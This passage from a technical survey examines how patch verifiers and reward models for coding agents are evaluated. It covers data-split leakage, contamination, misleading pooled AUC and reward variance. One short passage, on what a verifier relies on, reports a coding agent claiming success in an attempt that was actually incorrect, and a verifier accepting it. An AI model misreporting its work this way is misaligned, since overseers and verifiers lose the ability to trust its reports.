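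Two patches with the same meaning should have the same label, so if one is in the tuning set and the other is held out, the verifier can label the second correctly by memorizing the first. In tenfold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the patches at a time, a test patch with one equivalent patch has a 90% chance of having it in the training data. With two equivalent patches, the chance that at least one is there is 99%.

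A verifier may learn patterns from one bug's patches that don't help it judge patches for a new bug. *Enhancing APR with PRISM* (Song and Oh, 2025) shows a correct patch for the bug Chart-1 that changes `dataset != null` to `dataset == null`, and an incorrect patch for Chart-25 that makes the same change to the variable `masd`. If a verifier learned from copies of the Chart-1 patch to approve reversed null checks, it would judge all the other copies correctly but wrongly approve the Chart-25 patch.

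Duplicates are common enough to matter when splitting patches. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2019) started with 62,824 patches from eleven repair tools and discarded 37,777 (60%) as duplicates. Published splits contain them too. *R+R* (2025) reports 796 duplicates between the training and test sets of VulRepair, a dataset of security fixes. Separate collections also overlap. Researchers gathered 889 patches to develop one verifier, and 143 of these matched a patch in the 139-patch collection they meant to test it on. They removed the matches, but a check for matching code can miss patches that do the same thing in different ways.

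Removing every duplicate would not make a random split safe, because a verifier could still predict whether a patch is correct from the bug it belongs to. Suppose a bug has seven patches, six of them incorrect, and the verifier reads the bug report along with each patch. A random split will usually put most of the seven in the training set, and the verifier can learn to reject any patch that comes with this report. It would then be right about six of the seven without having learned anything from the patches themselves.

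The same problem arises in medicine when records from one patient end up on both sides of a split. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists as a warning sign that a model can predict the identifier from the features. This sign also applies to program repair, because if a simple model can tell from a patch's features which bug it belongs to, a verifier can too.

New examples should also be generated from existing patches only after the split. Some developers train verifiers on rewritten copies of patches, such as one with `x++` changed to `x += 1`. Others balance the labels with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class by blending real ones. Doing either before the split can put a rewritten or blended version of a held-out patch into the training data. Ye and colleagues avoided this in their cross-validation by applying SMOTE separately in each round.

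### Splitting by bug

The remedy for all of these leaks is to assign whole bugs to one side or the other. Tian and colleagues did this for QUATRAIN, a verifier that compares the bug report with a short description of the patch and estimates whether the one answers the other. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They collected 11,917 labelled patches from three Java benchmarks and removed exact duplicates, which left 11,352.
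2. They dropped bugs that had no bug report. This left 1,301 bugs with 9,135 patches, of which 1,591 were correct.
3. They dealt the 1,301 bugs at random into ten groups, and every patch went wherever its bug went.
4. They trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth, so no bug appeared on both sides.
5. They repeated this until each group had served once as the test set, then averaged the results.

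QUATRAIN's AUC was 0.886. To see how much the grouping mattered, the QUATRAIN paper tested a simpler verifier with and without it on the same data. This verifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and its inputs were numerical summaries of the bug report and the patch.

| How the patches were split | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, tenfold | 0.978 | 0.860 |
| By bug, ten groups | 0.780 | 0.344 |

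F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of correct patches that the verifier accepts. Accepting all 9,135 patches would give an F1 of 0.30, and the random forest did little better on bugs absent from its training data. Its AUC was 0.478 above chance with the random split and 0.280 above chance with the split by bug. About two fifths of its margin above chance with the random split therefore depended on training on other patches for the same bugs.

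Tian and colleagues also retrained two classifiers from earlier work, which scored 0.719 and 0.746. They tested these only on the split by bug, so the comparison with QUATRAIN is fair, but we can't tell how much the older classifiers would have gained from a random split, which was the usual practice at the time. The random forest results show that this gain can be larger than the difference between competing methods.

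QUATRAIN also needs a threshold, and the paper reports results on the test groups for nine thresholds. At 0.4, QUATRAIN accepts 92.7% of correct patches and rejects 61.7% of incorrect ones. At 0.5, it accepts 73.9% and rejects 87.0%. The paper's conclusion reports the results for 0.4. Choosing a threshold from these results would be tuning on the test groups. Nested cross-validation avoids this. In each round, the developer sets aside some bugs from the nine training groups, picks the threshold on those, and only then tests on the tenth group.

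For coding agents, patches should be grouped by issue instead of by bug. A policy that attempts an issue sixteen times can easily write the same fix more than once, so all sixteen attempts should go in the same set.

### Splitting by project

Splitting patches by bug can put the same fix in both the tuning and held-out sets. For example, Ye and colleagues note that the developers' patches for Closure-62 and Closure-63 in the Defects4J benchmark are identical. Bugs in the same project also share helper functions, naming habits and coding style, and a verifier may learn these instead of anything general about correctness. Holding out entire projects prevents both kinds of overlap.

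Ye and colleagues tested their verifier, ODS, on each of 26 projects after training it only on patches from the other projects. ODS describes each patch by 202 features of the code, such as whether the patch uses a global variable, and feeds them to an ensemble of decision trees. A test project has to be left out of every source of training patches. Apache's Math library, for example, appears in two of their three benchmarks, so they excluded its patches in both from training when they tested on it.

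Over all 26 rounds, ODS correctly identified 5,808 of 8,299 overfitting patches (70.0%) and 1,398 of 1,725 correct ones (81.0%). These two rates are more informative than its overall accuracy of 71.9%, because labelling every patch as overfitting would have been 82.8% accurate.

Math supplied more than half of the overfitting patches, and ODS caught 65% of those, against 76% in the other projects. Part of this difference may come from the smaller training set rather than from how unusual Math is, because leaving Math out cut the overfitting examples used for training from 8,299 to 3,625. Whenever a held-out project is large, the result reflects both the reduced training data and the unfamiliar code.

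Splitting patches at random, rather than by project, can inflate verifiers' scores and change which one ranks best. One classifier, which fine-tunes the language model BERT on labelled patches, had an accuracy of 79.7% and an AUC of 0.825 in fivefold cross-validation on 1,183 Defects4J patches. When five projects were held out one at a time, its average accuracy fell to 72.5% and its AUC to 0.718. A second classifier, which works from the structure of the code, fell less, from 75.4% to 69.0% in accuracy and from 0.803 to 0.751 in AUC. The BERT classifier therefore had the higher AUC on familiar projects but the lower AUC on new ones.

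A newer BERT classifier, trained to give similar representations to code with the same meaning, scored 88.4% in cross-validation. On held-out projects it scored 7.3 to 12.0 points lower, ranging from 76.4% for Closure to 81.0% for Chart. Even these scores may be too high, because the model trained on 485,106 pieces of code from the benchmark's projects before it saw any labels. The project split applied to labelled patches, and the published description doesn't mention removing the test project's code from this earlier stage.

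The drops combine two leaks, since ordinary cross-validation can put patches for the same bug, as well as patches from the same project, in both the tuning and held-out sets. Separating the leaks would take a third run on the same patches, split by bug. Only the difference in scores between the bug split and the project split reflects knowledge of the project.

Whether that knowledge counts as a leak depends on how people will use the verifier. A company that tunes a verifier on patches from its own repository, and will only use it there, has good reason to let it learn patterns specific to that repository. For that company, a split by bug gives the relevant estimate, and a split by project is too pessimistic. A developer who wants to release a verifier for any repository needs the project split, which is now common in research on patch classifiers. For example, Song and Oh divided 1,829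 patches by project into six groups and retrained two competing classifiers on the same splits as their own.

SWE-bench Verified is hard to split by project. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, its 500 issues come from only twelve repositories. Nearly half are from Django, and the five smallest repositories together supply about 8%, or roughly 40 issues. Holding out Django gives a large test of a single project and removes nearly half the tuning data. The five smallest repositories would cover more projects, but a rate measured on 40 issues has a standard error of 7.9 points if the true rate is 50%. Developers who want to test a verifier on many new repositories need issues from outside the benchmark.

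### Splitting by patch generator

Patches also show signs of the tool that wrote them. One repair tool deletes code, another copies lines from elsewhere in the file, and a language model may add comments. If a tool's patches are usually wrong, a verifier can do well by recognising the tool's style.

Ye and colleagues ran ODS on 902 patches from 19 repair tools, first with a random tenfold split and then by leaving out each tool in turn. ODS caught 620 of the 654 overfitting patches (95%) with the random split, but only 520 (80%) when the tools were left out. It classified about as many correct patches correctly in both tests. Three tools, SequenceR, SimFix and Nopol, accounted for 78 of the 134 overfitting patches that ODS missed when they were left out. For the other sixteen tools, it caught 89%. An average over tools can therefore hide a verifier's failure on one particular kind of patch.

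When this test holds out one tool's patches, the training data still includes other tools' patches for the same bugs, some of them near-copies. Preventing both kinds of leakage requires splitting by tool and by bug at the same time. The patches would form a grid with 19 columns, one for each tool, and ten rows, one for each group of bugs. Each round tests the patches in a single cell and trains only on patches outside both its row and its column. If the cells were equal in size, each round would train on 9/10 × 18/19, or 85%, of the data. The test cell would hold fewer than five of the 902 patches, so the results would only be useful after pooling all 190 rounds.

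A problem that is harder to fix arises when a patch's source predicts its label. In the larger dataset that Ye and colleagues built, developers wrote all 2,003 correct patches and repair tools wrote all 8,299 overfitting ones. Ye and colleagues had good reason not to label another 7,558 tool-written patches correct, since these had passed every generated test but that did not prove them correct. However, a verifier could do well on this dataset by distinguishing developers' code from tools' code, and holding out a project would not prevent this.

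QUATRAIN's results show signs of the same thing. Developers wrote 1,301 of the 1,591 correct patches, and their own commit messages served as the descriptions. A language model wrote the descriptions of the tools' patches. When Tian and colleagues replaced the developers' messages with machine-written ones, the AUC fell from 0.886 to 0.774. They attribute the drop to the lower quality of the machine-written text, but the verifier may also have been using human writing as a sign of correctness.

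Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They paired each of 1,073 developer patches that QUATRAIN had accepted with a randomly chosen bug report. QUATRAIN rejected 241 of the patches, which they take as evidence that it compares the patch with the report. It still accepted the other 832 (78%), even though the report now described a different bug.

Whether a patch is correct can depend almost entirely on where it came from. In one collection of 49,694 patches, nearly all the correct ones are one-line fixes by developers and all the incorrect ones come from repair tools. The first BERT classifier described above reached an AUC of 0.999 on it. The classifier's developers attribute this to simpler bugs and more training data, which may well be part of the explanation, but results on this collection can't rule out that the classifier learned to tell developers' patches from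 tools' patches. Testing it on correct and incorrect patches from the same generator would help settle this. Such a test is easy for a coding agent's reward model, because one policy produces both successful and unsuccessful attempts.

### What the base model has already seen

Modern reward models start from language models already trained on a large share of public code, possibly including the held-out repository and the developer's fix. Researchers call this overlap contamination. Splitting the labelled patches differently cannot undo it, because the exposure happened before tuning began.

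*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how fixes get into training data. Companies train on recent snapshots of repositories, and a fix merged years ago is usually still part of the code. Over 85% of the repositories behind six bug-fixing benchmarks appear in The Stack v2, a large public training set of code, and more than half of the benchmarks' fixes were still in place in their repositories. The age of an issue is therefore an imperfect guide to whether its fix is in the training data. For example, a fix from 2015 that someone rewrote in 2019 may be missing from a 2023 snapshot that contains a fix from 2022.

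Since companies rarely disclose their training data, Wu and colleagues test for exposure in two stages. They first check whether the model was trained on the repository. They pick snippets that recur in the repository's code, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess from context, then give the model the beginning of each and count exact completions. Suppose there are 20 snippets, and a model that wasn't trained on the repository has a 10% chance of completing each. It would complete two on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time, so six or more completions are good evidence of exposure.

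The second stage checks whether the fix was in the repository's last snapshot before the model's training cutoff. It compares the text of the fix with the snapshot and, if the result is unclear, runs the issue's tests on the snapshot's version of the code. On three open models whose training data is public, the method separated exposed from unexposed issues with an AUC of about 0.9.

They then removed the exposed issues from two benchmarks and recalculated the scores of the top ten submissions. On medium-difficulty issues, resolve rates fell by more than 20% of their original value, so a rate of 50% would drop below 40%. Medium-difficulty issues in SWE-bench Verified take an engineer one to four hours, and Brand and Denain put them at 8% of the benchmark. The estimate is rough because there were only about 40 of these issues before the removal and fewer after it. The remaining issues may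 also be harder for reasons unrelated to exposure.

The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise much better. That is plausible, but a model that can solve most issues unaided also gains less from remembering the answers.

Other experiments test for memorization directly. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts split each SWE-bench Verified issue into small pieces and revealed them one at a time to models that could not see the repository. They then checked whether each model produced specific details it had not yet been given. Every model did so for more than 65% of the issues, and recalled the content of the fix or its tests for more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of memorization, because someone who knows a library well could guess some of the other details.

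Guessing accounts for much of models' success at naming the right file. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files outside the benchmark.

Some researchers think contamination is a minor problem. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper, which found no correlation between an issue's difficulty and the date it was resolved. That was useful evidence about models whose training data ended partway through the benchmark's date range. It is weak evidence about current models, because SWE-bench dates from October 2023 and all its issues predate those models' training cutoffs, so comparing issues by date can no longer reveal an effect. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because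 of contamination.

These figures all concern models that write patches. A contaminated verifier has an easier task than writing a patch, because it only has to match candidates against a memorized fix. It could therefore rank patches for a famous Django bug very well but lack that advantage on a private repository. If the policy also reproduces the developer's fix from memory, the candidates will include a correct patch that is unusually easy to recognise.

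### Splitting by date

The most direct protection against training data contamination is to test on issues whose fixes appeared after every part of the system had taken in its last new data, whether in training the base model, fine-tuning the verifier or training the policy. The date of the fix matters more than the date of the report, since developers may discuss a bug for years before they solve it.

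This requires a steady supply of new issues, which *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) provides with an automated pipeline. The pipeline started with about 450,000 code changes linked to issues in over 30,000 Python repositories. Filters for licence, size and the presence of tests left about 153,400. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and the pipeline kept an issue only if the developer's fix made failing tests pass without breaking others. This left 21,336 issues from 3,468 repositories. The benchmark drawn from them has 294 issues from 169 repositories and is meant to be refreshed as new issues arrive.

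Badertdinov and colleagues compared models on this benchmark and on SWE-bench Verified, and concluded that contamination may have inflated some models' scores on the older one. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of contamination, because the benchmarks differ in their repositories and screening as well as their dates. People checked every issue in SWE-bench Verified, whereas the new pipeline relies on a model that agreed with human judgements of test quality only 67% of the time. Lower scores on the newer issues could therefore partly reflect unfair tests.

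Scores do not always fall on newer issues. Brand and Denain mention that SWE-bench Multimodal, a related benchmark, reported a model doing better on issues from after its cutoff, though the sample was small and those issues may have been easier. A difference in difficulty between older and newer issues can hide the effect of contamination or be mistaken for it.

Comparing two verifiers with different training cutoffs helps separate the effect of exposure from that of issue difficulty. Suppose verifier A's base model has a cutoff at the end of 2024 and verifier B's has one at the end of 2025. Both choose among the same candidate patches for issues from 2024 and 2025. A's Best@K falls from 60% on the 2024 issues to 50% on the 2025 issues, while B's falls from 64% to 61%. Only A's base model was exposed to the 2024 issues but not the 2025 issues. If harder issues lower both verifiers' scores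 by the same 3 points, the other 7 points of A's fall come from the change in exposure. This estimate depends on that assumption and on having enough issues to distinguish 7 points from noise.

Once an issue is public, later models may train on it, so a date split is valid for a particular model rather than for a benchmark. Even when the issues are new, a verifier can still use what it knows about the surrounding code if they come from familiar repositories. No single way of splitting prevents every leak, so a verifier meant for new projects and new policies needs a held-out set that is separate from the tuning set in several respects at once.

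| Unit kept on one side | Leak it closes | Leak it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, after removing exact duplicates | The same code in both sets | Reworded copies, and other patches for the same bug |
| Bug or issue | Reworded copies for one bug, and the bug's usual label | Fixes shared between bugs, and the project's coding habits |
| Repository | Fixes and habits shared within a project | Code copied between projects, the style of each generator, and pretraining on the repository |
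| Generator | The style of a particular tool or policy | Other generators' patches for the same bug, and pretraining |
| Date, after the last training cutoff | Pretraining on the fix itself | Familiarity with older code in the repository, and the style of each generator |

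## Which measurements on held-out data show that a verifier is good?

A developer with a well-chosen held-out set still has to decide what to measure on it. Research on coding agents mostly reports Best@K, the share of issues for which the verifier picks a correct patch from K candidates. Shum and colleagues found that two verifiers could score almost equally well on Best@K but have opposite effects when used as rewards in reinforcement learning.

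### Two verifiers with nearly the same Best@K

Both verifiers were trained on 20,000 labelled attempts to resolve issues. Verifier A's data had a 2:1 ratio of successful to unsuccessful attempts and came from several policies and several collections of issues. Verifier B's data had a 1:4 ratio and came from a single collection and an outside model. On SWE-bench Verified, using the verifier to choose among patches raised the resolve rate by 4.7 points with A and 4.5 points with B. When the verifiers supplied the reward in training, the policy improved steadily with A, but with B its progress was erratic and training eventually collapsed.

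The verifiers did differ on two other measures. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was a third of B's. Shum and colleagues also plotted the verifiers' scores for 32 attempts at each of eight issues. A gave high scores to successful attempts and low scores to unsuccessful ones, while B's scores for the two groups overlapped. They conclude that a reward model needs good AUC and calibration as well as good Best@K.

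One such pair is enough to show that a good Best@K doesn't guarantee a usable reward. A was better on both of the other measures, so we can't tell from this pair which one matters.

Shum and colleagues then trained policies with their final verifier, SWE-RM, which learned from about 100,000 attempts. The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified from adding its score to the test result could be partly luck, but the combined reward also came first on four other benchmarks (all figures are percentages):

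| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated model is a third verifier, not B. It was trained on only 5,000 attempts, and Shum and colleagues describe it as comparable on Best@K but worse on AUC and calibration. The policy trained with it did far worse everywhere. The comparison omits the policy's results before training, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall arose because training made the policy worse and how much because training failed to improve it.

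### Choosing from many patches

Best@K should rise with K, since more candidates give the verifier more chances to find a correct patch. Shum and colleagues found that it could fall when the verifier was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain an attempt unlike anything in the training data, and a single incorrect patch with a mistakenly high score is enough to make the verifier choose wrongly. If 2% of incorrect patches get such a score, the chance of at least one is 15% among eight incorrect patches and 48% among 32.

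Verifiers trained on more than 20,000 examples generally improved as K grew. Beyond 25,000 examples, extra data added little to Best@K but continued to improve calibration. The two measures also did not change together when Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of successful to unsuccessful attempts in the training data. With patches from their stronger policy, calibration error ranged from 0.121 to 0.541, while Best@32 stayed between 69.4% and 71.8%. The verifier with the highest Best@32 had a calibration error of 0.299.

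For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the false acceptance rate limits what a large pool can achieve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that submits a random accepted patch. Let *p* be the share of correct patches for an issue, *t* the share of those that the verifier accepts, and *f* its false acceptance rate. As the pool grows, the chance of submitting a correct patch approaches

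t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p)).

With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the limit is 0.18/0.26, or 69%, even though a large enough pool is almost certain to contain a correct patch. Accepting every correct patch would raise the limit only to 71%. Halving the false acceptance rate would raise it to 82%.

Best@K also needs to be compared with the results of random and perfect choice. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested SWE-RM on eight attempts per issue by a newer policy, Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its Best@8 was 61.6%, while random choice would have given 58.6% and perfect choice 76.2%. SWE-RM therefore gained only 3.0 of the 17.6 points available, even though its score was close to the 62.0% that Shum and colleagues had reported for one of their own policies.

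The same figure can obscure tied top scores. SWE-RM gave its top score to more than one attempt in about 18% of issues. A checklist verifier built on the method of Raghavendra and colleagues did so in 89% of issues, on attempts from another policy, and its Best@8 was only 1.1 points above random choice. When ties are this common, the tie-breaking rule largely determines which attempt is chosen.

### Pooled AUC can favour the wrong verifier

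AUC uses every patch, not only the one the verifier ranks highest. But researchers usually compute it by pooling patches from all issues, so a verifier can get a high AUC by recognising easy issues and scoring their patches higher.

Suppose an easy issue has three correct patches and one wrong one, and a hard issue has one correct patch and three wrong ones. Verifier C scores every patch for the easy issue above every patch for the hard one, but within each issue it ranks the wrong patches above the correct ones. Verifier D reverses both orderings, so it scores the hard issue's patches higher but ranks correct patches first within each issue.

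| | Verifier C | Verifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Order of scores, highest first | easy: wrong, 3 correct; hard: 3 wrong, correct | hard: correct, 3 wrong; easy: 3 correct, wrong |
| Pairs within an issue ranked correctly | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Pairs across issues ranked correctly | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Pooled AUC | 9/16 = 0.56 | 7/16 = 0.44 |
| Best@4 | 0% | 100% |

Verifier C has the higher AUC, but it always selects a wrong patch, while random choice would be right half the time. Verifier D has an AUC worse than chance, but it always selects a correct patch. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates such reversals to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

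Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for the mixture:

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within issues) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between issues)

Here λ is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which both patches belong to the same issue. For verifier C, this gives 6/16 × 0 + 10/16 × 0.9 = 9/16. If every issue has the same number of attempts, λ is at most one divided by the number of issues, so it is tiny on a real benchmark. Shum and colleagues compute AUC over 32 attempts at each of 500 issues, so λ is at most 0.002. At least 99.8% of the pairs in their AUC therefore compare patches for different issues, which a system never has to do when choosing a patch.

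Their results include a likely example. The verifier of Pan and colleagues had an AUC of 0.776 on attempts by one policy, almost the same as SWE-RM's 0.783. But its Best@32 was 51.2%, compared with 62.0% for SWE-RM. A single attempt by that policy resolved 51.6% of issues, so using this verifier to choose among 32 attempts brought no gain. Part of the reason may be that the verifier can read only 32,000 tokens. In another of their tests, just 12.5% of attempts fit within that limit.

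Experiments on maths problems show how large the effect can be. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts whether a model's answer will be right from the model's internal state after just four tokens. The pooled AUC was 0.849, but on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare, the AUC within problems was 0.496, no better than guessing, because the predictor had learned which problems were easy. On another dataset of 192,315 solutions, Bulut predicted each outcome from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, without looking at the solution, and reached an AUC of 0.873.

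Computing AUC separately for each issue and then averaging solves this problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this, giving equal weight to every question that has both correct and incorrect answers and excluding the rest. A verifier that gives every attempt at an issue the same score gets exactly 0.5 on this measure. The method requires several attempts per issue, and issues that the policy always or never solves contribute nothing.

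Recognising easy issues is still useful. Zhou and colleagues tested four scores based on a model's token probabilities, and all four were better at separating easy questions from hard ones than right answers from wrong ones. The team therefore used the scores from the start of each answer to decide how many answers to generate, and those from the end to weight the answers in a vote. This method used 82.4% fewer tokens than a vote among 256 answers per question and was slightly more accurate.

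### What reinforcement learning uses

A verifier's scores can match the true success rates and still give the policy a different average update than the true labels would. Shum and colleagues claim otherwise in a theoretical argument supporting their case for calibration. Suppose half of a policy's patches are correct and the verifier gives every patch 0.5. Its calibration error is zero, but all patches earn the same reward, so on average the policy learns nothing.

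The argument also assumes that training uses the raw scores, whereas their own experiments normalise them. For each issue, the policy makes 16 attempts, and each attempt's reward becomes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the issue) / standard deviation for the issue

Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 become advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Subtracting 0.6 from all four scores would greatly change the calibration error but leave the advantages the same.

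Yao and colleagues say that a verifier used to choose among attempts at an issue needs only to rank them correctly. They add that training with rewards centred within each issue also requires the differences between scores to be right, though all the scores for an issue can be too high or too low by the same amount. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says that verifiers that score patches one at a time need calibration on an absolute scale. Such calibration is unnecessary for choosing among patches for a single issue, but it is needed when the same threshold is used for all issues.

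B's collapse is therefore not fully explained. Nearly all of its deficit in AUC came from comparisons between issues, which normalised training ignores, and some of its calibration error may also have cancelled out. The overlapping scores on eight issues suggest that B probably ranked attempts badly within issues too, but Shum and colleagues don't report AUC within issues.

Normalisation can turn meaningless differences in score into full-sized updates. For example, scores of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499 produce the same advantages as the four scores above. Yao and colleagues avoid this by discarding groups in which the attempts get nearly the same score, and by not dividing by the standard deviation.

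For verifiers that accept or reject, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses an idealised model of GRPO, a common training method with the same normalisation. In this model, the effect of training depends on J, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. Training increases accuracy if J is positive and reduces it if J is negative. If J is zero, accuracy drifts. Pooling across issues can be misleading here too. A verifier that accepts all four patches for the easy issue above and none for the hard one accepts 3/4 of correct patches and 1/4 of incorrect ones, so the pooled J is 0.5. But every patch for an issue earns the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing.

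Some training methods include a check on how attempts at the same issue are ranked. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) multiplies a learned critic's contribution to the advantage by the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for attempts at the same task. If the correlation is zero, the contribution vanishes, and if it is negative, the contribution changes sign. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way resolved 18.3% of issues on SWE-bench Lite, against 14.6% when trained on test results alone. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares only attempts at the same task with the same test result, and limits the extra reward so that a failing attempt can never outscore a passing one.

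### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

Even a verifier that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor source of rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the policy's outputs for a prompt. The time needed to achieve a given improvement grows without limit as this variance approaches zero, at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3.

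A verifier that always scores correct patches above incorrect ones can train a policy more slowly than one that makes mistakes. Suppose a policy writes correct and incorrect patches equally often. One verifier always gives correct patches 0.51 and incorrect ones 0.50. Another gives them 0.9 and 0.1 but swaps the two scores a fifth of the time, so correct patches average 0.74 and incorrect ones 0.26. In training on raw scores, the average push towards correct patches is proportional to the difference between these averages, which is 0.01 for the first verifier and 0.48 for the second. The policy therefore learns 48 times as fast from the second verifier at the start of training.

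Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training a language model to follow general instructions, with a strong reward model standing in for human judgement. They compressed that reward model's scores into a narrower range to make a version that was still perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 and correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs. True quality rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. Across the reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's outputs.

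The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial model. Accuracy still matters in longer training, where less accurate rewards stop helping sooner and can start to do harm. It is also decisive for selection, since a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for choosing among outputs. Dividing by each issue's standard deviation would remove the handicap in the patch example, because it makes a difference of 0.01 count as much as one of 0.8.

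Program repair provides similar evidence. Yao and colleagues trained a policy using checklist scores for unfinished attempts. These scores agreed with the final test results on only about 60% to 65% of pairs, yet the policy resolved 51.6% of issues, compared with 49.7% for one trained on the test results. The margin is small, and the checklists had drawn on test results from earlier attempts at the same issues, so the checklist-trained policy also relied on tests indirectly.

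The best reward model can also depend on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, different reward models gave the best results for different policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models poorly matched to the policy or to its training prompts could score well on the benchmark and in selection but give weaker results in reinforcement learning. Among six well-matched reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, while the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. A developer who wants to predict training results should therefore test a verifier on patches generated by the policy it will train.

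### What a good score depends on

None of these measures reveals which parts of the input a verifier relies on. When Jain and colleagues retrained their verifier on the patch alone, they also retrained it on the full record without the agent's commentary:

| Input to the verifier | Accuracy | Best@26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Full record without the agent's commentary | 68.8% | 41.4% |
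| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Jain and colleagues stress the role of the agent's commentary. In one incorrect attempt that the verifier accepted, the two passages that received the most attention were the agent's claims of success. But removing the commentary lowered the score by only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance with 500 issues. Giving the verifier only the patch lowered the score by 5.2 points. Most of that loss came from removing material other than the commentary, including commands and their output, and some of that material is legitimate evidence about the patch.

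Retraining a verifier without the commentary shows how well it can perform, but doesn't measure how much the original verifier depends on the commentary. A more direct test of that dependence would leave the patch and commands unchanged, rewrite the commentary to claim success or admit failure, and measure how much the score changes. The two reduced verifiers differ by only 0.8 points in accuracy but by 3.8 points in Best@26, which is another reason not to rely on a pooled measure.

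### Matching the measure to the use

| Use of the verifier | What to measure on held-out patches |
|---|---|
| Choosing one of K patches for an issue | Best@K at the K in use, beside random choice and Pass@K, with the share of ties |
| Accepting or rejecting patches with one threshold | Precision and false acceptance rate at a threshold fixed beforehand |
| Giving developers a probability that a patch is correct | Calibration error, on patches with a realistic share of correct ones |
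| Deciding which issues deserve more attempts | AUC between issues |
| Reward normalised within each issue | AUC within issues, and whether score differences exceed noise, on the current policy's patches |
| Reward from raw scores | AUC within issues, calibration error and reward variance, on the current policy's patches |

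## What does a gap between tuning and held-out scores indicate?

A verifier that scores 80% on its tuning set and 74% on a held-out set may have overfitted. The held-out patches may also be harder to judge, or the six points may be luck. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a gap into parts that correspond to these explanations:

gap = overfitting to the tuning data + difference between the two kinds of data + chance

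"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used for about a decade, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. On ImageNet, classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. Most of the drop came from the new images being harder, since keeping only the easiest of them brought scores almost back to their original level. If tuning on the old images had caused the drop, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because they came after years of it, but the ranking hardly changed and the better classifiers lost slightly less.

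A developer with only one verifier can still compare it with the same model before tuning. Mohsin and colleagues published the numbers for such a comparison on issues increasingly different from the training data.

### A model that tests its own patches

Mohsin and colleagues train a model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, that writes both the patch and the test that judges it, so it serves as both policy and verifier. They fine-tune it on 5,061 records of earlier attempts and then apply reinforcement learning with their composite reward, which weights a correct patch at 3.0, verification at 1.0, edit placement at 0.4 and reproducing the bug first at 0.2.

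The verification term pays the model's test for rejecting wrong patches, so training needs a supply of them. Most come from altering the model's own patch, for example by shifting a boundary or reversing a condition. Some alterations follow fixed rules, called operators, and a separate language model writes others. The model also makes six attempts at each issue, and the other five can supply more wrong patches. Only patches that fail the issue's own tests count as wrong. The term is then

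VERIF = share of wrong patches rejected + 0.5 if the test rejects all of them + penalty

The penalty is −0.5 if the test accepts the model's own patch when that patch is wrong, −0.25 if it rejects the patch when it is right, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the test rejects seven of ten wrong patches. If the model's own patch is correct and the test accepts it, VERIF is 0.7. With the two smaller terms at their maximum, the reward is 3.0 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 4.3. If the model's patch is wrong and the test accepts it, VERIF drops to 0.2 and the reward to 0.8. A rejection counts only when an explicit check in the test fails, so a crash adds nothing to the reward.

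### Subtracting the untrained model's gap

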